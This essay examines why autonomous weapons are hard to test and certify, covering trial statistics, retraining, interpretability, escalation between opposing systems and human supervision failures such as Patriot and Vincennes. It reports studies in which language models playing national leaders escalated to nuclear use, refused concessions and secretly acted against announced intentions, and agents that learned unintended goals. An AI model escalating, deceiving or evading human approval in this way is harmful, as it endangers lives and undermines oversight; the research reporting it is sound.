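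Independent trials are also harder to achieve than they seem. If testers make 30 flights at each of ten sites, and whether the drone fails depends entirely on the site, perhaps on the colour of the soil, they have made 300 flights but run only ten independent trials. A drone that passes at all ten sites could still fail at 26% of all sites.

### When war differs from the trials

All these figures assume that the trials resemble real use, but in war the trials do not. If 2% of real sorties involve a condition that no trial included, and the drone fails on half of those, its failure rate in use is at least 1%, even after 300,000 trials without a failure. Another 300,000 trials of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because they would not include that condition either.

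This is another case of distribution shift, and an enemy can deliberately make it worse. If the enemy identifies the condition that causes the failures and creates it on half of all sorties, the failure rate rises to 25%. The Go program KataGo had an outstanding record against ordinary opponents before anyone searched for an opponent that could beat it.

Testers should hire their own people to look for weaknesses. But if those people find none, testers still can't calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how good the search was. Random opponents, for example, hardly ever exposed the weakness of Gleave's simulated runner.

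### Certification after updates

Restarting testing after every update is often wasteful for hand-written software, because a programmer who corrects the battery gauge can usually show that the change doesn't affect the targeting code.

Retraining a neural network gives no such assurance, because it can change any of the parameters, and each parameter may affect many outputs. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2022) describes the best-known danger, catastrophic forgetting, in which a model learns new data and loses the ability to classify the old. A drone retrained to recognise trucks under nets could become worse at recognising buses, even if its retraining included the old pictures.

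Some checks take less work than a full restart of testing. Testers can run the old and new versions on the same 100,000 recordings and review only those where the two disagree. If there are 40 disagreements, one person can watch them all in a morning. This method is good at catching damage to old abilities, but it can't show how the new version will behave in conditions that are missing from the recordings.

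Ilachinski (2017), in *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, argued that a single "check the box" period is not enough to certify a system that learns from experience, and that the system needs retesting at intervals that depend on what it has been through. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires new tests when a system's behaviour changes, but it does not ensure there is time to run them. *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* argues that armed forces can already field software faster than anyone can objectively assess it, and that one faulty update could set off failures across connected systems. The X-62A team, which had a safety pilot in the cockpit, sometimes changed the jet's flight control software within a day, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real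 jet*.

### Why inspecting the code does not settle the matter

If a weapon follows hand-written rules, an inspector can look for the line that determines when it attacks. A neural network's readable code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and it would look much the same in a drone that attacked tanks as in one that attacked ambulances, because the difference lies in the parameters. Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, give two reasons why people cannot follow the parameters: a network combines more variables than anyone can picture at once, and thousands of its units contribute to an output without any single unit determining it.

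Formal verification avoids the need to understand the parameters. Instead of trying inputs one at a time, a program proves that an output stays within limits for every input in a range. Take a tiny network that turns a crosswind of *x* metres per second into a rudder angle in degrees:

angle = 2 × max(0, *x* − 1) − max(0, *x* − 3)

Each "max" is a unit that is either off, with an output of 0, or on. Below 1 metre per second, both units are off and the angle is 0. Between 1 and 3, only the first is on, and the angle is 2*x* − 2, which rises to 4. Between 3 and 5, both are on, and the angle is *x* + 1, which rises to 6. So the angle never exceeds 6 degrees in crosswinds from 0 to 5 metres per second, which no number of test flights could establish because they can't cover every wind speed in that range.

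The number of on-off combinations can double with every unit. With 300 units there are up to 2³⁰⁰, a number with 91 digits, although a good verifier can rule out most of them in groups. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University verified properties of networks of that size, which advised uncrewed aircraft on how to avoid collisions. They proved, for instance, that a network would always advise a strong right turn if another aircraft was near and approaching from the left. They also found an input that broke one of the rules they had expected to hold. Later verifiers have handled much larger networks, but mostly to check narrow properties, such as whether a tiny change to the pixels of one picture can alter the label a network gives it.

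An engineer can define the property "the rudder never moves more than 6 degrees" exactly, but not "the drone never attacks an ambulance", because nobody can specify which of all the possible arrangements of pixels show an ambulance. Faster verifiers would not solve this problem. A proof also covers only the network, so it offers no protection if a sensor feeds the network false data.

Interpretability research tries to work out what a network's parts do. In 2020 OpenAI researchers studied an agent that played CoinRun, the game in which other agents were later found to be heading right instead of seeking the coin. They identified parts of the network that responded to coins and to particular obstacles. When they edited the network to make it blind to one kind of obstacle, the agent ran into that kind more often. Understanding of larger systems is less complete. In 2025 Anthropic traced how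 one of its language models reached certain answers, and reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

As of late 2026, there seems to be no published method that turns a large network into a complete set of readable rules. Interpretability can still suggest tests. If engineers found that their drone's decision to attack depended heavily on motion blur, they would know to test it on parked tanks. But not finding such a cue would be weak evidence that none exists. An explanation can also be persuasive without being correct. A heat map that highlights a truck's outline may reassure a commander even if the software also relies on the road behind it.

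Kwik and Van Engers conclude that using fully opaque AI in weapons could violate the law of armed conflict, and urge developers to balance performance against interpretability. Ilachinski saw a stricter trade-off, in which people can either have a certain level of performance or understand how the system achieves it. That seems too strong, since Heron's head-on attack was effective and easy to explain once people had watched it.

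### What unpredictability consists of

People who call a drone unpredictable may mean that they don't know the rule it follows, that they don't know its surroundings, or that it contains some randomness.

Even a drone with hand-written rules can be unpredictable when its surroundings are unknown. Better reconnaissance and a smaller search area help with this. A neural network can be unpredictable even in a studio with fixed lighting, because its owners know exactly what is in front of the camera but not how the network will respond to a new object. Interpretability and further tests can help with this problem, but reconnaissance does not because the surroundings are already known.

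Designers might deliberately make a drone swerve left or right at random, so that a gunner can't learn the pattern. This kind of randomness is the easiest to measure, because testers can repeat one scenario 1,000 times and count the swerves. It is also fairly harmless if both swerves are acceptable. Kwik and Van Engers point out that randomness and learning in the field both help a system against a clever enemy but make it harder to predict.

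*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, made predictability a subject in its own right in the debate on military AI. It examines how much predictability is appropriate for a given use and how to assure it. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) summarises the institute's view that predictability depends on a system's surroundings and on how well the user understands the system, and is not static or universally measurable.

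Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define the "predictability problem" by asking "what will an AI system do?" The problem covers correct results as well as errors. A drone might correctly identify an enemy truck and destroy it on the only bridge that its own side meant to cross that night. A test would record no error, but the drone's owners neither foresaw nor wanted the result. Taddeo and colleagues recommend making such risks "as low as reasonably practical", but accept that this would not be enough by itself.

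Ilachinski's CNA study gives several reasons why tests struggle to rule out surprises. An autonomous system has too many possible internal states for anyone to check them all. Its behaviour also depends on surroundings that testers cannot fully list, and it may respond to them in new ways. Nor can testers measure the operator's trust by examining the machine alone. The Pentagon's 2012 directive required testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", but Ilachinski found that existing methods could not do so. The requirement is difficult in any case, because testers can plan tests only for behaviour they have thought of.

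### A way to measure predictability

Predictability is still partly measurable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats it as how well someone can anticipate a system's performance and safety. This suggests measuring it by asking people to forecast results and scoring their forecasts.

In the earlier example of two drones, the older one failed on 20 of 1,000 sorties, all of them among the 40 flown in fog, and the newer one failed on 10, with no pattern. Before each sortie, an operator states the probability of failure. The operator then receives a penalty equal to the square of the difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Weather forecasters use the same score.

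| | Older drone | Newer drone |
|---|---|---|
| Total penalty for always forecasting the average rate | 19.6 | 9.9 |
| Total penalty for the best available forecast | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Share of the penalty that knowledge removes | 49% | 0% |

The best forecast for the older drone is 50% in fog and 0% otherwise, while the best for the newer one is 1% every time. These forecasts earn almost the same total penalty, so a tester who looked only at that total would call the drones equally predictable. The bottom row shows the difference in predictability because it removes the effect of the newer drone's greater reliability.

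The score depends on the operator as much as on the drone. A recruit who had never heard about the fog would find the older drone just as unpredictable as the newer one. A score from one region also may not hold in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt study how far anyone can predict an agent's behaviour in new situations from its behaviour in old ones. The drone that attacked whatever moved is a simple example of the difficulty, because everything it did in training also fitted the intended goal.

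Even so, requiring operators to forecast the results of realistic trials accurately would be more concrete than requiring weapons to be "sufficiently" predictable. No published military standard seems to require such forecasts.

### Military testing in 2025 and 2026

The best public evidence on how armies test weapons comes from the United States, where the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, was struggling even before it shrank. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, January 2025) reported the office's own view that testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against emerging technologies such as AI.

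Four months later, Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff. In his memo of 27 May, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he blamed redundant work for slowing the delivery of weapons. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 89 civilian posts before the memo, 30 the following month and 45 by January 2026. The number of weapon programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173.

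The remaining staff told GAO that they had been assigned more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk that weapons would reach soldiers with undocumented shortfalls. They also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programmes, according to a letter from members of Congress to Hegseth (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). New autonomous weapons could easily be among the roughly 95 it did not oversee.

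The office oversees tests that the army, navy and air force mostly run themselves, and those tests continue despite the cuts. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said the cuts might reduce the quality of the office's second opinions without affecting safety. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, and its published findings do not name a weapon that failed because of them. However, GAO warned of problems that nobody would notice, and such problems are hard to count.

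The Pentagon has also been slow to adopt better testing methods. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) compared the Pentagon's rules with good practice in product development, such as involving testers early and testing in repeated rounds. GAO found that these practices were largely missing from the rules for the two types of programme that account for most weapons spending. By August 2026 the Pentagon had addressed none of GAO's 13 recommendations, according to the letter from Congress. DOT&E says it needs more people with software and data skills to quantify the risks of systems that use AI.

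Outsiders can check less than before. By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from the office's website. In September 2025 the DoD Office of Inspector General issued its *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025), which covers a programme to buy large numbers of cheap autonomous systems. The report is classified except for its title, so the public cannot tell whether the systems did well or badly.

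Certification is a further obstacle for aircraft. In 2024 Colonel James Valpiani, who headed the Air Force's test pilot school, said there was no pathway to certify an aircraft to fly under machine-learning control, partly because the system's reasoning can be opaque. The Air Current, an aviation publication, calls proving such algorithms safe the "fundamental problem" for their use in flight. European civil regulators issued guidance on machine learning that year but left reinforcement learning for a later edition. The X-62A could fly because older safety software and a human pilot could take over, so nobody had to certify the learned policy as safe on its own.

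### The comparison with older weapons

Defenders of autonomous weapons can correctly reply that nobody tested older weapons exhaustively either. In June 2025 the US Air Force dropped 14 of its largest bunker-busting bombs on Iranian nuclear sites. *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that all of them worked as intended and that DOT&E then removed the bomb from its oversight list. Taken alone, 14 successes are compatible with a failure rate of 19%.

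Untested changes have also made older weapons fail. The M16 rifle jammed in Vietnam partly because the US Army had changed the gunpowder in its cartridges after the early trials. Soldiers died holding jammed rifles, and the scandal was one reason Congress created DOT&E in 1983.

But engineers also understand a bomb's physics, so they don't have to judge it by 14 drops alone. If it falls correctly from 10,000 metres and from 12,000 metres, it will almost certainly do so from 11,000. They can be much less confident about how a neural network will behave between the cases they have tested, as the rings of stones that beat KataGo showed.

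A faulty shell usually lands near its line of fire, and a commander can keep people away from there, but a drone that picks the wrong target can strike anywhere in its search area. When UNIDIR released a later report, Holland Michel said that all complex weapons fail but that the failures of autonomous ones are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Rifle failures are inevitable too, but "wide" and "unforeseeable" describe a real difference, at least for drones with a large search area and a learned rule.

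Soldiers might be a better comparison, since nobody tests them exhaustively or can read their brains. But armies have long experience of how soldiers go wrong. A confused soldier can ask for orders, and a hundred soldiers seldom make the same mistake in the same second, as a hundred drones with the same parameters might. The reply about older weapons is therefore strongest for a learned system that does one narrow job in conditions close to those of its trials, and weakest for a drone that searches a whole district for days using software that is only two weeks old.

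## How opposing autonomous systems can escalate a conflict

A drone's makers can test it only against opponents they own, build or imagine. In a war, it may meet a system that a rival designed in secret, and the outcome will depend on both designs. Eckersley, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, ranked such interactions as the greatest danger, partly because they would be impossible to model.

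### Two systems that each pass their tests

Two armies guard a border with autonomous drones. Army A's system answers any attack with 1.2 times the force, so if ten drones attack, it sends twelve. Army B's system answers with 1.1 times the force. Neither rule looks reckless, since many generals would call a slightly stronger reply good deterrence.

In a simple example, system A answers each strike with 1.2 times the force it received, and system B answers with 1.1 times. A's testers don't know B's rule, so they guess that B will back down a little and answer with 0.8 times the force. In their simulator, each full exchange multiplies the force by 1.2 × 0.8, or 0.96, so every clash dies out. B's testers make the same guess about A and get 1.1 × 0.8, or 0.88. Both systems pass their tests, but when they meet, each full exchange multiplies the force by 1.2 × 1.1, or 1.32, so the clash escalates.

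If a clash starts with force *F* and the two sides' factors are *a* and *b*, then after *n* full exchanges the force is

*F* × (*ab*)ⁿ

If each exchange multiplies the force by 1.32, ten exchanges multiply it by about 16. At one exchange a second, a clash that began with five stray drones would involve waves of 80 after ten seconds.

The growth stops if *ab* is below 1, and either army can make that happen alone. If A lowered its factor to 0.8, the force would shrink by 12% with each exchange. But A would then answer every attack with less force than it received, which its generals might see as an invitation to attack. The fear of being the only side to show restraint also drives the arms race. Even a shrinking clash can do a lot of damage. If *ab* were 0.96, one side's attacks would eventually add up to 25 times the first one.

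A pause also stops the growth temporarily. If it comes after three exchanges, the force has reached only 2.3 times its original level. Growth resumes from there if both systems restart with the same rules, so someone has to use the pause to change the rules or establish that the first attack was a mistake.

This can happen even if nobody chooses a factor above 1. Two systems ordered to match each attack exactly would behave the same way if one overcounted the incoming drones by 20% and the other by 10%, perhaps because they counted decoys.

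*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) recounts a harmless example of escalation between automated systems. In April 2011, two Amazon sellers' pricing programs drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out the programs' rules from the daily prices. The first set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, and the second set its price at about 1.27 times the first's, so the price rose by roughly 27% a day. A tester who looked only at the first program, which always undercut its rival, would have expected it to keep prices down.

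The booksellers could have compared their rules, but armies have good reason to keep theirs secret. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* points out that an enemy can exploit a system whose behaviour it can predict. Paul Scharre, who had earlier led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, wrote the 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Secrecy protects each system from the enemy but makes it harder to foresee how the two will interact. Running a system against copies of itself doesn't solve this, because the copies behave in many of the same ways.

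The ten-second figure holds only for very fast weapons. A drone that flies at 25 metres a second needs 40 seconds to cover a kilometre, so a full exchange between bases a kilometre apart takes at least 80 seconds, and ten take over 13 minutes. An attentive officer could intervene in that time. Exchanges lasting a second or less are realistic for jamming, cyberattacks, lasers and guns at close range. Altmann and Sauer describe a scenario of this kind, in which two swarms wait close together during a political crisis and each side's software must react to signs of an attack within a split second or risk losing its drones. If the software mistook sunlight for a rocket flame, it could start the fighting.

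### Swarms

The same arithmetic can apply inside one army's swarm, because each drone reacts to its neighbours. In the 1980s the programmer Craig Reynolds made simulated birds flock by giving each one three rules: keep a distance from its neighbours, match their direction and stay near them. The flock could split around an obstacle and join up again, although Reynolds had given the birds no rule for doing either.

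An armed swarm might follow the rule that a drone has a 30% chance of joining in when it sees a neighbour attack, so that several drones hit the same target. If each drone has two neighbours that might join, every attack prompts 0.6 more on average, and a false alarm by one drone leads to about 2.5 attacks in total. But when the swarm flies closer together to pass through a narrow valley, each drone may have five such neighbours. Every attack then prompts 1.5 more on average, and one false alarm can spread through the whole swarm. Testers who flew the swarm only over open country would miss this problem, because a false alarm there would waste only a few drones.

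The Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 small Perdix drones in 2016. War has provided little evidence about swarms so far, because most drones in Ukraine don't cooperate with one another, as Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast.

### The flash crash of 2010

Stock traders have far more experience than militaries with competing programs that react faster than people. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the official account of the crash in *The Flash Crash*.

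At 2:32 p.m. in New York, an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its target was to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. At first, many of the buyers were high-frequency trading programs, which trade within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. These programs soon began trading the contracts among themselves. This raised trading volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep the contracts, and the higher volume made the selling program sell faster.

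By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the buy orders waiting in the market had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. The price then dropped 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second, according to US Senate testimony by Duffy (2010), who headed the company that runs the futures exchange. The exchange's computers automatically halted trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

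Individual shares had no such stop across all exchanges, so some exchanges halted or slowed trading in a falling share while others continued. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. By 3:08 most prices had returned to normal.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. Together, the short-term intermediaries never held a net position of more than about 6,000 contracts, which was enough on ordinary days but tiny compared with a sale of 75,000. The crash therefore did not need a program to malfunction. Its cause is still disputed. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader in London with manipulating the market, and regulators said his orders had contributed to the crash. Scharre's report concludes that automated trading at least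 made the crash worse. If manipulation did play a part, the crash was not purely an accident, but armies would still have reason to worry, because an enemy might deliberately try to set off their drones.

Regulators responded with trading halts, known as circuit breakers. From June 2010, if a share in the S&P 500 moved 10% or more within five minutes, trading in it paused for five minutes. The pause applied to every US stock market, whereas earlier halts had not bound other exchanges, according to *New Stock-by-Stock Circuit Breakers* from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 2013, a system that blocks trades outside a price band began to replace these pauses. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, falls of 7% or 13% in the whole market now stop all trading for 15 minutes, unless they come late in the day, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The halts contain sudden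 falls but do not prevent them. On one day in August 2015, more than 1,000 circuit breakers tripped.

### Would a flash war be similar?

Scharre argues that autonomous weapons could produce a "flash war", in which machines escalate faster than people can regain control. In Foreign Policy (2018), he pointed out that battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers that halt trading in markets. The comparison with markets is useful mainly because it shows that competing programs can drive each other out of control, but wars differ from markets in ways that could make this more or less likely.

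In financial markets, the SEC can halt trading on every exchange at once. It needs this power because, as 6 May showed, trading continues wherever nobody has stopped it. Opposing armies have no such shared authority, so each can pause only its own drones. In the border example, A could end the exchange by not replying, but only because B's system attacks solely in reply. A real enemy might use the pause to attack again.

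The exchanges also cancelled the worst trades, but nobody can undo a missile strike. Share prices recovered within about half an hour because the companies had not changed, whereas a few minutes of fighting could leave soldiers dead and the public demanding revenge, so the war could continue even after both sides had switched their drones off.

On the other hand, trading programs can buy and sell thousands of times while a drone is still on its way to its target. They also interact constantly, while opposing drones might be within range of each other for only a few hours and can run out of ammunition. The flash crash is good evidence that a runaway interaction is possible, but it doesn't show how likely one is in war, and no flash war has been documented.

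Rivals could partly make up for the lack of a neutral authority by agreeing on rules in advance. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their navies. Such an agreement would not require either side to reveal its software, but it would still depend on both keeping to it in a crisis.

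### RAND's wargame

Most of the evidence about escalation comes from games. RAND, an American research organisation, ran a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) in which human players commanded forces that included autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that nobody intended.

RAND also reports that players switched their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve. A government that wants to look committed in a crisis therefore has a reason to let its drones fire without approval, which removes the person who might have recognised a false alarm. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding the other side's signals, especially signals that it wants to de-escalate.

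This is the study closest to real autonomous weapons, but RAND calls it exploratory, and a single game can't show how often such escalation would happen. The designers of a wargame also decide how its machines behave, so some escalation is likely if they assume that autonomous systems reply quickly and forcefully.

### Language models as national leaders

Two later studies used language models as players, which let the researchers repeat their games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight fictional countries interacted over 14 turns, each representing a day. In each simulation, one language model played all eight countries. Every turn, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade deals to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times,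 for a total of 150 simulations.

The researchers gave each action a score: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear attack. In the scenario with no initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. No model's score fell by a statistically significant amount in any scenario. In some runs, the score jumped by more than 50% in one turn, and the researchers could not easily predict when this would happen.

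GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions. The rate was about 7% for a version of GPT-4 that had received no training to follow instructions or avoid harm. All the models date from 2023, and Rivera and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept. Each model faced only copies of itself, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when two different designs meet.

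In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself. On every turn, both leaders announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They chose at the same time, from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

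At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and all-out nuclear war occurred three times. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. After one side made a nuclear threat or attack, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Three games with an alliance at stake show how much the pairing of models can matter. Payne ranked the options on a scale that the models did not see, where 125 is nuclear signalling, 450 is the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 850 is a threat of strategic nuclear attack.

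| Players | Highest level reached | Length in turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 against itself | 125 | 40 |
| GPT-5.2 against Claude | 575 | 19 |
| Claude against Gemini | 850 | 16 |

Testing GPT-5.2 only against itself would have shown 40 turns without a nuclear attack. Against Claude, the conflict went nuclear even though GPT-5.2 itself stayed at or below 250. Each result comes from a single game, so chance may explain some of the difference.

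GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. The highest level it reached in a game had a median of 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Its opponents had often come to expect restraint and failed to predict the change. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not completely separate their effect from that of other details in the scenarios, but the difference is a good reason to test systems both with and without time pressure.

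Payne's simulation also included accidents, in which it occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident had replaced its less extreme choice. In the third case of all-out nuclear war, Gemini chose it deliberately.

These results are alarming but provide little evidence about weapons trained by reinforcement learning. Rivera and Payne tested language models as national leaders, and an army might use such models as advisers. A language model picks from a written list of options and draws on what people have written about strategy. Rivera and colleagues suspect that this literature pays more attention to escalation than to de-escalation. A drone's combat policy chooses turns and targets, and its behaviour comes from a reward function and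 a simulator. The drone's makers can't use either study to estimate how strongly it would respond to an attack.

The AlphaDogfight Trials came closer to a useful test in one respect, because the competing agents came from different companies. But the agents had to fight, so the trials could not measure escalation. A useful test would let separately trained systems leave each other alone and count how often they did.

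### When nobody is aboard

Some analysts expect uncrewed weapons to make escalation less likely, because a government can lose a machine without having to avenge anyone. Two incidents give this view some support. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. President Trump approved air strikes, then called them off, writing that they were "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". He said that a pilot aboard would have made a big difference. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the Americans had to bring it down in the water. The United States protested and resumed its flights.

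These two incidents could be exceptions, and American officials told reporters that the United States had answered the first with a cyberattack. But the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found the same pattern in wargames, where players who lost a drone retaliated less than those who lost a crewed aircraft.

In the same wargames, players were more willing to send a drone than a crewed aircraft on a risky mission. That fits the argument by Simmons-Edler and colleagues that replacing soldiers with machines makes small clashes more likely. More clashes could lead to more escalation overall, even if each one is less likely to escalate. If ten incidents with crewed aircraft each have a 20% chance of escalating, two will escalate on average. If drones halve that chance but cause 30 incidents, the average rises to three.

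In all of these cases, people also had time to decide how to respond. Trump could treat the loss of a drone as minor because the American reply was not automatic. Software that answered every attack with 1.2 times the force would have responded to the loss of the Global Hawk before anyone had told him about it. Its designers could program it to ignore the loss of a machine, but an enemy who found out could then shoot down drones without retaliation. A government can treat a clash between drones as minor only if the drones hit nothing but each other.

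## What human supervision and built-in limits can prevent

President Trump was able to call off air strikes on Iran in June 2019 because they could not begin without a person's decision. Armies can build a similar chance to stop an attack into a weapon by requiring an operator to approve each target or by letting an operator cancel the attack. They can also set limits before launch that work without an operator.

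### Approval and veto

An operator who has to approve each target can look at the picture and refuse if the truck-hunting drone's software mistakes a school bus for a truck. Approval can also stop a drone that has learned the wrong goal. An operator who saw it ignore parked tanks and propose a moving ambulance would know something was wrong, even without knowing what. An operator who can only veto attacks can stop the same mistakes if they notice them in time.

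When an operator is overloaded, requiring approval for each attack has very different results from relying on a veto. Suppose one operator supervises 20 drones, and each proposes a target every five minutes. That makes four proposals a minute, but if a proper check takes 20 seconds, the operator can check only three. Under an approval rule, the fourth drone keeps circling and the army loses an attack. Under a veto rule, the fourth drone attacks, so a quarter of the proposals go ahead unchecked. With 40 drones, five out of eight would go ahead unchecked.

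An operator under pressure might instead approve everything after a glance, and then approval would be no safer than a veto.

### The Patriot batteries in 2003

In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked with the system on and off since the late 1970s, describes how this went wrong in Iraq.

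Patriot was not a learning system. Its engineers adapted the rules of its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where mistaking a friendly aircraft for a target was hardly a concern. Patriot operates much lower, in airspace that friendly aircraft also use.

In late March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The rules allowed the battery to defend itself, and it fired, killing both men aboard.

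Commanders then wanted a second look before each shot, so they had crews keep the launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. In April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. A battalion officer ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But a ready launcher fires at once in automatic mode, and one launched an interceptor. According to Hawley, the interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18. The pilot died. The order had removed the commanders' safeguard, and the officer who gave it either did not know or did not remember that a launcher would fire.

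The Defense Science Board (2005) found that the crews' operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had "trained [them] to trust the system's software". It also blamed weak communication links and the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft, which had already done badly in exercises. Patriot did its main job well, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same month, so the two losses amounted to roughly one in 20,000 sorties. But they made up 18% of Patriot's engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

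After the second loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission to fire. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came after the order.

Hawley doubts that better discipline would solve the problem. People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right. The general who asked for Hawley's help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script.

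### The USS Vincennes in 1988

Human approval did not prevent the American cruiser *Vincennes* from shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes after the crew first detected the plane, the captain ordered them to fire, killing all 290 people aboard the airliner.

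The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the Aegis combat system on the ship that shot down the airliner worked as designed and collected accurate data. Early in the flight, an operator picked up a military identification code and announced that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left the equipment pointed at the airfield while the airliner flew away from it. A sailor looked for the flight in the timetable and missed it, partly because it had left 27 minutes late. The crew sent ten radio warnings, but none on air traffic control frequencies.

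The ship's consoles showed that the airliner was climbing, but a crew member kept reporting, and eventually shouting, that it was descending towards the ship. The officer who passed this on to the captain did not check it on the console in front of him, and by then the captain had less than a minute to decide.

Investigators attributed the altitude error to stress. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced that an attack is under way misperceives whatever doesn't fit. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, writes instead that the computer had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to an American jet that really was descending. When the captain asked about the old number, he got accurate information about the wrong aircraft. If Cox is right, part of the fault lay in how the system labelled its data, and a calmer crew might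 have made the same mistake.

The captain of the frigate *Sides*, a less capable American ship nearby, correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner, because it was climbing steadily and didn't react when he pointed his missile radar at it. He didn't tell the *Vincennes* because he assumed that its more advanced radar gave it a better picture. Too much trust in a machine therefore played a part here too, although the machine's data was correct.

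### How carefully people check today

Some recent evidence is encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. On pictures that were clear enough to check, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice an estimated 8% of the time, compared with 18% for young, university-educated civilians who had taken the same test in 2022.

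The 8% counts only people who changed their answer. Someone who had already made the same mistake as the software would also have failed to catch the error. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, although that description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. An army that exaggerated its testing could therefore make its operators less careful. The cadets were students answering a survey, so their answers may not show how operators would behave in combat.

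Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate. This can cancel much of the benefit of better software. Suppose a recogniser wrongly proposes 50 of every 1,000 vehicles as targets and an alert operator catches 80% of these mistakes, so ten get through. Engineers then cut the mistakes to ten, but the operator relaxes and catches only 20% of them, so eight still get through.

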